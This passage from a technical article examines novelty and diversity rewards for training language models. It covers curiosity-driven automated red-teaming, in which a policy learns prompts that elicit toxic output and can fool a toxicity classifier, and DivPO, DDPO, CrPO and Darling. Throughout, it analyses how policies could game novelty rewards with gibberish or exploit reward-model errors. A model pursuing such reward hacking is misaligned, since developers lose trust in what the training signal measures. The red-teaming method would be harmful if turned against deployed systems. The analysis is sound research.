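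*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) gives the agent a memory that stores embeddings of past observations. The agent earns a larger bonus when its current observation is more than a few steps from all of them. This can keep the agent from getting stuck watching a television with only a few pictures, because each one soon becomes familiar. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which treats watching the noisy TV as reward hacking, points out that a television with endless new pictures could still trap an agent forever.

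A language model can generate endless new text by itself. Suppose a policy with the 10,000-word vocabulary from the earlier example has written 100,000 random prompts of ten words each. It has used at most 900,000 of the 100 million possible two-word sequences, so the next random sequence has less than a 1% chance of having occurred before, and random text would still score as almost entirely new. Burda and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

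### A small model that writes test prompts

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) applied a history-based reward to *red teaming*, which means writing prompts to find out when another model gives unwanted responses. The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, about a quarter the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 model mentioned earlier, so the work is mainly of historical interest.

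The policy receives some input text and writes a test prompt x. The target model answers with y, and a classifier estimates the probability that y is toxic. If training rewards only this score, the policy soon finds a few prompts that work and repeats them, leaving most of the target's weaknesses untested. Hong and colleagues therefore maximised the average of

R(y) − β · log(p(x)/q(x)) − λ_E · log p(x) + λ_B · B_BLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x)

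where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the prompt under the policy and under the original GPT-2.

| Term | What it contributes | Weight | Depends on earlier prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(y), the task reward | The classifier's score, from 0 to 1 | 1 | No |
| KL penalty | A cost for moving away from the original GPT-2 | 0.001 | No |
| Entropy bonus | More reward for prompts that are improbable under the current policy | 0.01 | No |
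| Negative self-BLEU | A cost for sharing word sequences with earlier prompts | 1 | Yes |
| Negative embedding similarity | A cost for resembling earlier prompts in meaning | 1 | Yes |

The KL penalty is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language, but at a weight of 0.001 it does little to prevent nonsense. Suppose a fluent prompt is 10²² times as likely under the original GPT-2 as a string of random words. The penalty then gives the fluent prompt an advantage of 0.001 · ln(10²²), or about 0.05, which the random string can cancel by scoring 0.05 higher on either novelty term.

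The entropy bonus, on average, equals the policy's entropy, so it encourages random choices. However, a policy can choose at random from the same small set of prompts throughout training. The two novelty terms address this by comparing each new prompt with everything the policy has generated earlier in training. Self-BLEU, defined above for a set of answers, here measures the new prompt's overlap with the earlier prompts. The embedding term uses its cosine similarity to them. Hong and colleagues write this term as a sum over the earlier prompts, but they also describe it as bounded between 0 and 1, which only makes sense for an average.

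### Why repeated text loses its reward

In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Hong explains that repeating a prompt the model has already seen generates no curiosity, which pushes the model to create new prompts. This description is nearly exact for the self-BLEU term. Once a prompt is in the history, every word sequence in a second copy has a match, so the copy's overlap is 1 and the term falls to its minimum of −1.

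The embedding term falls much more slowly because it is an average. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts, and a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to them. If the policy then writes m copies of that prompt, the average similarity for the next copy is

(10,000 · 0.2 + m) / (10,000 + m)

The similarity is 0.20008 after one copy, 0.21 after 100, and 0.6 after 10,000. The longer the history, the smaller the penalty for each repetition. Self-BLEU won't prevent the policy from repeating one unusual idea many times if it keeps changing the wording.

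### What each term contributed

Hong and colleagues ran their ablations on a text continuation task. The policy saw the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews continued the text. Each method ran with three random seeds, and the main comparison covers about 100,000 prompts per method. *Quality* means the percentage of prompts that led to a toxic response. Using all the terms gave about the same quality as using only the task reward and KL penalty, but much higher diversity on both self-BLEU and embedding distance.

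They also tried rewarding the diversity of the target model's responses instead of the prompts. This did not make the prompts similarly diverse, because it did not reward the policy for writing new ones.

The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity and quality slightly but left self-BLEU diversity unchanged. Adding the self-BLEU reward increased both kinds of diversity, and combining the entropy bonus with both novelty rewards gave the highest diversity.

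Two simpler remedies worked less well than the novelty rewards. A stronger KL penalty increased diversity but lowered quality, because it held the policy close to the original GPT-2, which was not good at the task. No penalty weight tested matched the novelty rewards on both quality and diversity. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased diversity, but by far less than the novelty rewards did.

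These results support rewarding difference from past outputs over rewarding randomness alone. But the evaluation used the same two kinds of measure the policy was trained on, so a policy that gamed them would also have looked successful. The best evidence against such gaming is that the self-BLEU reward also improved embedding diversity, which it did not measure directly.

### The penalty on gibberish

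Hong and colleagues guarded against nonsense in only some of their experiments, and they describe the safeguard only in an appendix. In the tasks where the target model follows instructions, they penalized each prompt by the probability, as estimated by a separate classifier, that it was gibberish. They applied the same penalty to the simpler reinforcement learning method, and report that every method learned to avoid it easily, so most of the text was not gibberish. They describe no such penalty for the text continuation task. Some of the diversity measured in the ablations may therefore have come from garbled text.

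The task reward gives some protection because a useless prompt should score poorly. But according to MIT CSAIL, random text can trick the toxicity classifier into giving a high score, which is why the researchers added the gibberish penalty. They anticipated this problem but don't report a run without the penalty in which the policy collapsed into nonsense. They did observe that the policy sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, which one target model tended to continue instead of treating as instructions. This exploited a weakness in the target model, whereas random text would exploit the novelty reward itself.

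Hong and colleagues also warn that novelty rewards can dominate the training objective unless developers tune their weight. The right weight may depend on the model and the task, although they used the same weights throughout. With a self-BLEU weight of 1, an exact copy of a perfectly successful prompt gets 1 from the task reward and loses 1 for overlap, so it does no better than a completely new prompt that fails, leaving the other terms aside. With a weight of 0.1, the copy keeps 0.9 of its reward, so the model is still rewarded for repetition. With a weight of 10, avoiding overlap matters far more than succeeding at the task. They suggest a training method that puts the task reward first and only then maximises novelty.

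### Comparing with the nearest past outputs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, try to fix the slow decay of the embedding reward. They show mathematically that as the history grows, each new text has less effect on the average over the whole history, so a policy can keep returning to an outlier. They report seeing this when they ran Hong and colleagues' method, which produced texts that drifted mostly in one direction through embedding space. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, which shows the drift clearly but can't show how often the policy repeated an idea.

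Their reward averages the similarity over only the 16 nearest texts in the history. Once the history contains 16 copies of a text, another copy gets the minimum reward, however long the history is, because all 16 neighbours are identical to it. They also turned the task score and the gibberish penalty into constraints. Training raises the weight on a constraint when the policy's average violates a set threshold and lowers it when the average meets the threshold, so developers no longer have to set these two weights by hand.

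The table compares the methods at similar success rates, averaged over three seeds. Higher numbers mean more variety in the last two columns.

| Training method | Success rate | 1 − self-BLEU | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and KL penalty | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 |

Most of the improvement came from having a novelty reward at all. These runs included the gibberish penalty or constraint, so nonsense is less likely to explain the improvement than in the original ablations. The newer method clearly increased word variety further, but its gain in embedding distance was smaller than the variation between seeds.

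A separate ablation replaced the 16 neighbours with the whole history. This raised the average embedding distance from 0.391 to 0.411 but lowered scores on the three other diversity measures. Zhao and colleagues point out that the whole-history version directly rewards average distance. Changing the gibberish constraint back into a reward made little difference. These experiments all used GPT-2 policies, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work for large models.

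*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and uses only the most similar earlier attempt in a sequence:

diversity reward = 1 − max over earlier attempts of similarity

A single exact copy reduces this reward to zero. The method also removes the part of each embedding that represents the attempt's goal, so the reward depends only on differences in style.

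### Limiting the reward for novelty

Other designs limit how much a policy can gain from being unusual. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), a chess position receives a reward of 1 only if it meets the quality conditions and passes several novelty filters. One filter requires the entropy of the generated sequence to exceed a threshold. Entropy above the threshold adds no reward, so the policy has no incentive to maximize randomness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty to its curiosity reward to keep a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating it. Both measures are precautions rather than responses to reported gaming.

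Some later rewards measure novelty against something other than past outputs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) returns to a curiosity module, but applies it only where the chosen token was improbable enough. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty against a frozen reference model and adds a capped bonus only to correct answers. Because the reference model doesn't change, an unusual answer would still count as novel however often the policy repeated it. The method partly avoids this by comparing novelty scores within each group of answers, so that identical answers earn no bonus over one another.

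Keeping outputs different from earlier ones does not necessarily make them more useful. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to AI training methods and rewarded it for how well they worked when a program ran them. In the main experiment, the model converged on simple ideas, which raised the average reward but not the best result. The researchers then added a penalty for word overlap with ideas from the previous round of training (epoch). The similarity between rounds stayed steady, which they interpreted as continued exploration, but the ideas did not work markedly better than without the penalty. Because the penalty covered only the previous round, the model could have avoided it by alternating between two sets of ideas, though the researchers don't report this happening.

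## Choosing preference pairs that favour rare good answers

Developers can also promote variety without adding a novelty term to the reward. With DPO, they can build preference pairs in which the chosen answer is an unusual one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method, DivPO, in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

### How DivPO builds a pair

For each prompt, the model samples a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO pairs usually set the answer with the highest score against the one with the lowest. DivPO considers more candidates on both sides. If s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores in the pool, a setting ρ between 0 and 50% defines two sets:

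chosen set: all answers with a score of at least s_max − ρ · (s_max − s_min)

rejected set: all answers with a score of at most s_min + ρ · (s_max − s_min)

DivPO chooses the most diverse answer in the chosen set and rejects the least diverse answer in the rejected set. If ρ is 0, the pair is the same as in ordinary DPO. If ρ is 50%, every answer in the pool is a candidate.

Training then uses the unchanged DPO loss. With p as the policy and q as the reference model, the loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r is

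loss = −log σ( β · log(p(y_c)/q(y_c)) − β · log(p(y_r)/q(y_r)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the policy shifts from the rejected answer towards the chosen one.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three criteria for diversity. The first treats the answer that the model itself gives the lowest probability as the most diverse. The second counts how often each word occurs in the set and favours answers made of rare words. For the third, they asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to pick the most and least unusual answers.

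### A worked example with six answers

Suppose a model answers "Give one idea for a rainy afternoon" 100 times and produces only six different answers. The scores and counts in this example are invented.

| Answer | Quality score | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bake some fresh bread | 0.90 | 45 |
| Watch an old film | 0.85 | 25 |
| Draw your street from memory | 0.75 | 6 |
| Sort your receipts | 0.55 | 2 |
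| Take a nap | 0.25 | 20 |
| Gravel sing of Tuesday | 0.10 | 2 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.80. With ρ = 25%, the chosen set contains everything that scores at least 0.70, and the rejected set contains everything that scores at most 0.30. The next table shows the pair for several values of ρ, with diversity measured by the counts.

| ρ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
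| 0 (ordinary DPO) | Bake some fresh bread | Gravel sing of Tuesday |
| 10% | Watch an old film | Gravel sing of Tuesday |
| 25% | Draw your street from memory | Take a nap |
| 50% | Sort your receipts | Take a nap |

Ordinary DPO reinforces bread, which the model already suggests almost half the time, and rejects a random string that it rarely writes. With ρ = 25%, DivPO reinforces a good but rare idea and rejects a poor but common one. Bread and the film are neither chosen nor rejected, so they can only lose probability indirectly, as other answers gain it. With ρ = 50%, DivPO chooses a dull idea because it is rare.

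### Personas

The first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a single prompt, which asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. Valid outputs with all three attributes received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. Because all valid outputs had the same score, each DivPO pair matched a rare valid persona with a common one. The researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs so that the model would keep producing the required format.

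They then drew 10,000 personas from each model. To measure diversity, they divided the number of different names, cities and occupations each by the number of valid outputs, then averaged the three ratios. In online training, the current policy generates a new pool of responses at every step, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs.

| Model | Diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
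| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Offline DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO produced 45.6% more diverse persona attributes. This figure is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. In relative terms, DivPO's diversity was more than six times that of online DPO. But online DPO is an easy baseline to beat, because its diversity had collapsed far below that of the original Llama model. DivPO's gain over the original model was 30 points.

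That comparison probably understates the improvement, because Llama produced only about 4,550 valid personas and a smaller sample usually contains a higher share of distinct names. The number of distinct first names rose from about 1,390 to 5,190.

The quality of the extra names is less clear. The format check accepts any string, so an invented name or a misspelt city gets the full reward. The researchers also scored the personas with ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, but its average scores ranged only from 0.134 to 0.142 across all the models, so it may not detect such faults.

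### Story keywords and the effect of the threshold

In the second experiment, the task was to list five words for a story with a given title. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles, and ArmoRM scored them. The researchers then sampled 16 answers for each of 1,000 test titles, which allows at most 80 different words per title. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM gave the trained model's answer a higher score than the original Llama model's.

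| Model | Different words per title | Mean quality score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 40% |

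These runs used the probability criterion. The reported 74.6% increase in story diversity compares DivPO at ρ = 30% with DPO (54.3 words against 31.1). At this setting, DivPO's win rate was 68% and DPO's was 84%, although Lanchantin and colleagues describe the win rates as similar. The win rates match at ρ = 10%, but there DivPO's diversity gain was only 10%. No setting combined the large diversity gain with a win rate equal to DPO's.

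DivPO still offered a better trade-off than the alternatives. At any given quality score, it was at least as diverse as DPO with other values of β or the original model at other temperatures. Small differences may not mean much, however. DivPO with ρ = 1% produced five fewer words per title than ordinary DPO, although the two should use almost the same pairs.

Word frequency did about as well as probability. At ρ = 20%, it gave 43.0 different words and a win rate of 79%. Using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge of diversity gave the same win rate but only 36.7 words.

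The gain was much smaller in complete stories. The researchers had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each set of keywords. At ρ = 30%, the 16 stories for a title contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 without any special training. The advantage over DPO therefore fell from 75% in the keywords to 15% in the stories. One of the printed examples includes "echoicism" and another "Chimarera", and made-up words like these raise the count of different words even if the plot isn't new.

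The story experiments measured diversity only through word counts, compressibility and the model's own probabilities, so they did not directly compare plots. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, reports that emotional arcs and types of opening still collapse in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Weighting pairs instead of selecting them

DivPO discards most of the pool. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs and give more weight to those with an unusual winner. Their method, Diversified DPO (DDPO), multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight δ:

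DDPO loss = δ(y_c) · DPO loss

To calculate δ, they measure the average embedding distance between an answer and all the other answers to the same prompt. They rescale these averages so that the most typical answer gets 0 and the weights add up to the number of answers. For example, if four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. A pair won by the last story then counts four times as much as one won by the second, and a pair won by the first doesn't count. The weights can use embeddings of meaning, style or both.

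The training data consisted of about 421,000 stories written in response to 96,000 prompts on a Reddit forum. In each pair, the story with more upvotes won. At least half of the prompts had exactly two stories. For these prompts, both stories get a weight of 1 because each is equally far from the other, so the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Its effect must therefore come entirely from prompts with more than two stories.

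Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. The stories from the Llama model trained with both kinds of weight were close to the human stories in diversity of meaning and slightly less diverse in style. A reward model trained to predict upvotes gave its stories nearly the same quality score as GPT-4o's. However, the reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the actual votes, which are also a noisy measure of quality.

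Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. Each comparison covered 50 prompts, with three raters per prompt and a majority vote. Some of the votes were undecided.

| DDPO compared with | Has the best story | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO is a better test of the weighting than the comparison with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was not trained on the Reddit stories. Against ordinary DPO, the difference in quality was not statistically significant. The difference in diversity was significant, but the raters barely agreed on diversity (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

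The raters also read 100-word summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the stories themselves. A summary can hide broken prose, and would probably leave out slips like the one in a DDPO story where an admiral notices "the admiral's eyes glaze over in horror". Distance between stories also doesn't ensure that they fit the prompt. For a prompt about someone who trembles after becoming king, one of the four DDPO stories was about a child whose family hunts marine spirits.

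Chung and colleagues also compared DDPO with a version of DivPO. DDPO was more diverse, but DivPO usually scored slightly higher on quality. Their version of DivPO chose the top and bottom quarters of the stories by rank rather than by score range, and it had to relax this filter for prompts with few stories. The result may therefore not apply to DivPO with a pool of 100 answers. When each prompt had at most four stories, DDPO's quality fell, perhaps because too many winners had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced diversity somewhat.

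### Adding novelty, surprise and quality

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four properties of the winning answer:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

The method, called CrPO, scales each score to between 0 and 1. Diversity is an answer's average embedding distance from the other preferred answers, as in DDPO. For novelty, CrPO measures how far apart in meaning the words within an answer are, then takes the absolute difference between that figure and the same figure for the preferred answers to that prompt. Surprise is higher when another language model, Gemma 2 27B, gives the answer a lower probability. A reward model supplies the quality score.

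Random text would score highly on surprise and probably on novelty, and a low quality score wouldn't cancel these because the terms are added. With all four λ set to 1, an answer that scores 0.1 on quality and 0.9 on each of the other three terms gets a weight of 2.8, while one that scores 1 on quality and 0.3 on each of the others gets 1.9. The main protection against random text is that people wrote all the training answers and rated the winner of each pair as more creative than the loser.

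The pairs came from MuCE, a collection of over 200,000 human answers to psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for a rope. Ismayilzada and colleagues selected 42,058 English pairs, keeping only answers whose rating all the annotators agreed on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct and found that adding each term raised the matching score, usually with little loss of quality. This result is partly circular, because they measured diversity, novelty and surprise with the same formulas they had used in training.

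NoveltyBench provides a more independent test. The CrPO models produced more distinct answers than every comparison model, but a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone had higher quality. In the human evaluation, 15 people made 320 comparisons of sentence completions, judging which was more creative. The version with diversity, novelty and surprise beat every baseline, and adding the quality term made the results slightly worse.

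That evaluation covered only four prompts and twenty pairings of models, with about 16 comparisons per pairing. Raters also saw only the best four of each model's 16 answers to a prompt, ranked by the sum of the four automatic scores. The results suggest that the models can produce creative answers but don't show how often they produce bad ones.

Ismayilzada and colleagues found that CrPO had a harmful side effect: the models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them. About 1% of the training pairs came from a test that asks for ways to take revenge or sabotage someone, which may have contributed. They didn't isolate the cause, so the result doesn't show that the models gamed the diversity score.

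### How far a fixed pool prevents gaming

Because the pairs in a fixed pool exist before training starts, the policy can't be rewarded for producing a new kind of nonsense during training. This is an advantage over the history-based rewards of Hong and colleagues, which apply to whatever the policy writes next. Human-written pools, like those used for DDPO and CrPO, are even safer because they contain few random strings. None of the three studies reports a policy that collapsed into nonsense.

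A fixed pool restricts which answers enter training, but not what the policy learns from them. If many chosen answers share rare words, DPO can make rare words more likely everywhere, including in combinations that no answer in the pool contained. This could explain the odd words in DivPO's sample stories, though no one has tested it.

The selection step can also pick answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In the rainy-afternoon example, suppose the reward model gives "Gravel sing of Tuesday" a score of 0.80 by mistake. Ordinary DPO still chooses bread, which scores 0.90, but DivPO with ρ = 25% chooses the random string, because it passes the threshold and is rarer than the other candidates. DivPO can therefore choose a bad answer that scores only close to the top, if it is rare enough, whereas DPO chooses one only if it outscores every other answer in the pool. DDPO and CrPO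 have a milder form of this problem, since they give extra weight to an odd answer that wins its pair by mistake.

Lowering ρ reduces the risk, but it also reduces the gain in diversity. A threshold can't correct an error that the reward model makes consistently. Lanchantin and colleagues found one such error in the keyword task, where ArmoRM did not penalise answers with the wrong number of words. They set the scores of those answers to zero in their evaluation. The probability criterion could make the error worse during training. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so longer answers tend to count as more diverse. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report that the policy exploited this.

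Criteria for choosing preference pairs can favour short answers, as distinct-n does. *Diverse, not Short* addresses this by keeping the answers in its pairs similar in length. Training on only 3,000 such pairs increased the diversity of words and meaning in answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of OLMo 2, with little or no loss of quality.

### What repeated rounds change

Online training removes much of the protection of a fixed pool, because the policy writes the answers for the next round. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a type of nonsense that the reward model overrates. The probability that a pool of 100 answers contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With a fixed pool, it stays at 10% throughout training. With online training, if DivPO chooses these answers whenever they appear and training raises their frequency to one in a hundred, the probability rises to 63%.

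Once a particular nonsense answer becomes common, it is no longer the most diverse candidate, so DivPO stops choosing it. This correction is only partial, because the answer never enters the rejected set while its score remains high. A policy that produces a new random string each time avoids even this correction, just as the noisy TV always shows a new picture.

In the persona experiment, repeated rounds of online training raised DivPO's diversity from 45.0% to 54.1% with the word-frequency criterion but lowered DPO's from 20.4% to 8.5%. DivPO's preference pairs kept favouring rare personas over common ones, whereas DPO's did not favour one valid persona over another. With the probability criterion, DivPO's diversity hardly changed (45.7% offline and 46.3% online), and its ArmoRM score fell slightly.

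The experiment tested only one prompt, and its reward was a format check, not a learned model of quality. It therefore can't show whether online DivPO would exploit a reward model that overrates odd text. The keyword experiment did use a learned reward model, but only with fixed pairs.

DDPO and CrPO also used fixed data. Chung and colleagues tried a standard online reinforcement learning method in pilot runs, but it didn't work, and they call for tests of their approach in online training. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes such a test as a GRPO baseline, which samples a new group of answers at each update and multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score.

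## Darling: multiplying quality by semantic difference

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which uses the product of quality and diversity as a GRPO reward. They used it to train models with up to 70 billion parameters and presented the work at ICLR 2026.

### The classifier and the diversity score

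Darling measures difference with a classifier that predicts whether two answers are equivalent. For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on NoveltyBench's human annotations, because the benchmark's classifier accepts only 512 tokens. Theirs accepts up to 8,192. It matched the human labels on 78% of 100 test pairs, compared with 79% for the original. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse on the same pairs.

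The classifier's decisions sort a group of n answers into semantic clusters. An answer's diversity score D is the share of the other answers that lie outside its cluster:

D = (n − number of answers in its cluster) / (n − 1)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it scores 2/3. The remaining jokes each differ from all three others, so they score 3/3.

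The paper's formal notation reverses this. It defines the score as the average distance to the other answers, but sets the distance equal to the classifier's output, which is 1 when two answers are equivalent. Read literally, a "bug" joke would score 1/3 and a unique joke 0, so the policy would get the most reward by repeating itself. This must be a slip, because the worked example is not reversed and *Creative Priming* restates the method with the formula above.

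The training reward is the product

reward = quality × D

where the quality score comes from a reward model or, in mathematics, from a program that checks the answer. Li and colleagues also changed how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, which matters a good deal for the results.

In the earlier example, a reward model scores two answers 1.0 and 0.9, and a policy trained on quality alone with a weak KL penalty ends up giving nearly all its probability to the first. Under Darling's product reward, if the policy gives the first answer with probability p, that answer earns 1.0 · (1 − p) on average, and the second earns 0.9 · p. The two rewards are equal at p = 1.0/1.9, or about 53%. Above that point, the first answer earns less than the second, and training lowers its probability. Small errors in the quality scores therefore no longer determine which answer gets nearly all the probability.

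If all the answers in a group fall into one cluster, every D is 0, so the same formula makes every reward and advantage 0. The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, even about quality. Darling can keep a policy from collapsing, but it provides no training signal on prompts where the policy has already collapsed completely.

### Adding or multiplying

A simpler design would add the diversity score, weighted by w, to the quality score. Suppose a group of four answers to "Give one idea for a rainy afternoon" contains three wordings of one idea and a random string. The quality scores are made up for this example.

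| Answer | Quality | D | Product | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake some fresh bread | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| Make a homemade loaf | 0.85 | 1/3 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| Try baking a loaf | 0.80 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gravel sing of Tuesday | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

The random string ranks last with a weight of 1 and first with any weight above 1.2. With a weight of 2, it is the only answer that scores above the group's average, so training makes random strings more likely and all three sensible answers less likely. The right weight depends on the range of the quality scores, which differs between reward models. Li and colleagues say they multiply because of this mismatch of scales. Doubling all the quality scores doubles all the products and leaves the ranking unchanged.

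But multiplying also has a hidden setting, the zero point of the quality scale. A reward model learns from comparisons, so only the differences between its scores matter, and adding 0.3 to every score wouldn't change its predictions. The shift wouldn't affect ordinary GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, but it would affect Darling. In the table, the first bread answer would then earn 1.20 · 1/3 = 0.40, the same as the random string (0.40 · 1 = 0.40). With any larger shift, the random string would earn more.

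Negative quality scores cause a worse problem. Suppose a poor answer scores −2 and belongs to a cluster of three, while a slightly better one scores −1 and is unique. After multiplication, the poor answer gets −0.67 and the better one gets −1, so the worse answer ranks higher because the policy repeated it. A group of identical answers would earn 0, which is more than any varied group of negative answers would earn.

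The reward model used for the open-ended tasks can produce negative scores. In the code published with Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, the score is a weighted sum of the network's final values, so it can fall below zero. Li and colleagues rescale the diversity score to lie between 0 and 1 (as defined above, it already does) but describe no such step for quality. If most answers scored above zero in training, the problem would have been rare, and the rise in diversity suggests it did little harm. The problem can't occur in mathematics, where quality is 1 or 0.

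A variant in *Creative Priming* avoids negative values by converting the reward model's score s before multiplying:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − T)/τ))

Here T is a threshold and τ sets how sharply quality rises around it. With τ = 1, an answer two points below the threshold gets a quality of 0.12, and an answer two points above gets 0.88. Developers still have to choose T, but this way they choose the zero point deliberately.

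GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, raise the more basic objection that multiplying quality by diversity can rank a worse policy above a better one. In their example, answers A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. A policy that always gives A has the highest possible average quality but no diversity, so its product is 0. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time averages 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 and therefore ranks higher.

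This theoretical argument applies only partly to Darling. The best policy under the product still splits its answers evenly between A and B. Darling's update also scores each answer separately, so a sample of C always earns 0 and can never exceed the group's average.

When a prompt has only one good answer, Darling rewards the policy for sometimes giving a bad one, provided the bad answer has a small positive quality score. Suppose the good answer has a quality of 1.0 and the policy can also give a bad one with a quality of 0.1. By the same calculation as above, the two rewards are equal when the bad answer's probability is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Training on quality alone would remove the bad answer almost entirely.

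Prompts that don't allow several valid answers were probably common in the open-ended training runs, because Li and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The vast majority of WildChat prompts are of this kind, so Zhang and colleagues had to filter the collection for NoveltyBench.

### Results on open-ended requests

The open-ended experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and sampled eight answers per prompt. They compared Darling with ordinary GRPO, DivPO (for the smaller model only) and GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives higher rewards to answers that are less probable under the policy.

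In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the model's answer over one by GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for GPT-4o's bias toward long answers. EQ-Bench is a rating based on comparisons of creative writing judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Distinct answers is NoveltyBench's count of clusters, and distinct-4 is distinct-n for four-word sequences. Higher scores are better on every measure.

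| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 | 93.2% |
| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 | 94.6% |
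| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 1346 | 3.15 | 95.2% |
| Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Ordinary GRPO reduced the 8B model's distinct answers by 61%. The true loss may be larger. The classifier's errors alone can produce a count of about two, so the measured count of 2.08 could mean almost complete collapse. Darling kept the original diversity and had the best quality scores in the table at both sizes. The 70B model, which started out less varied, gave 1.3 more distinct answers with Darling than it did originally.

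Distinct-4 reflects almost none of this. At 8B, it fell by only about one percentage point under GRPO, and at 70B it rose even though the number of distinct answers fell. Developers who tracked only distinct-4 would have concluded that GRPO did not harm diversity. One reason for the mismatch may be that the score, as Li and colleagues describe it, is an average over answers, so it may mostly measure repetition within an answer.

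They also sampled from the trained models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. At both sizes, Darling offered a better combination of quality and diversity than GRPO or the original model, so raising the GRPO model's temperature did not match Darling's results.

On the hard mathematics and coding prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, which also uses GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B Darling model won 31.1% of comparisons and the GRPO model won 33.9%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also arise if Darling's reward encouraged some inferior answers to questions with one right answer.

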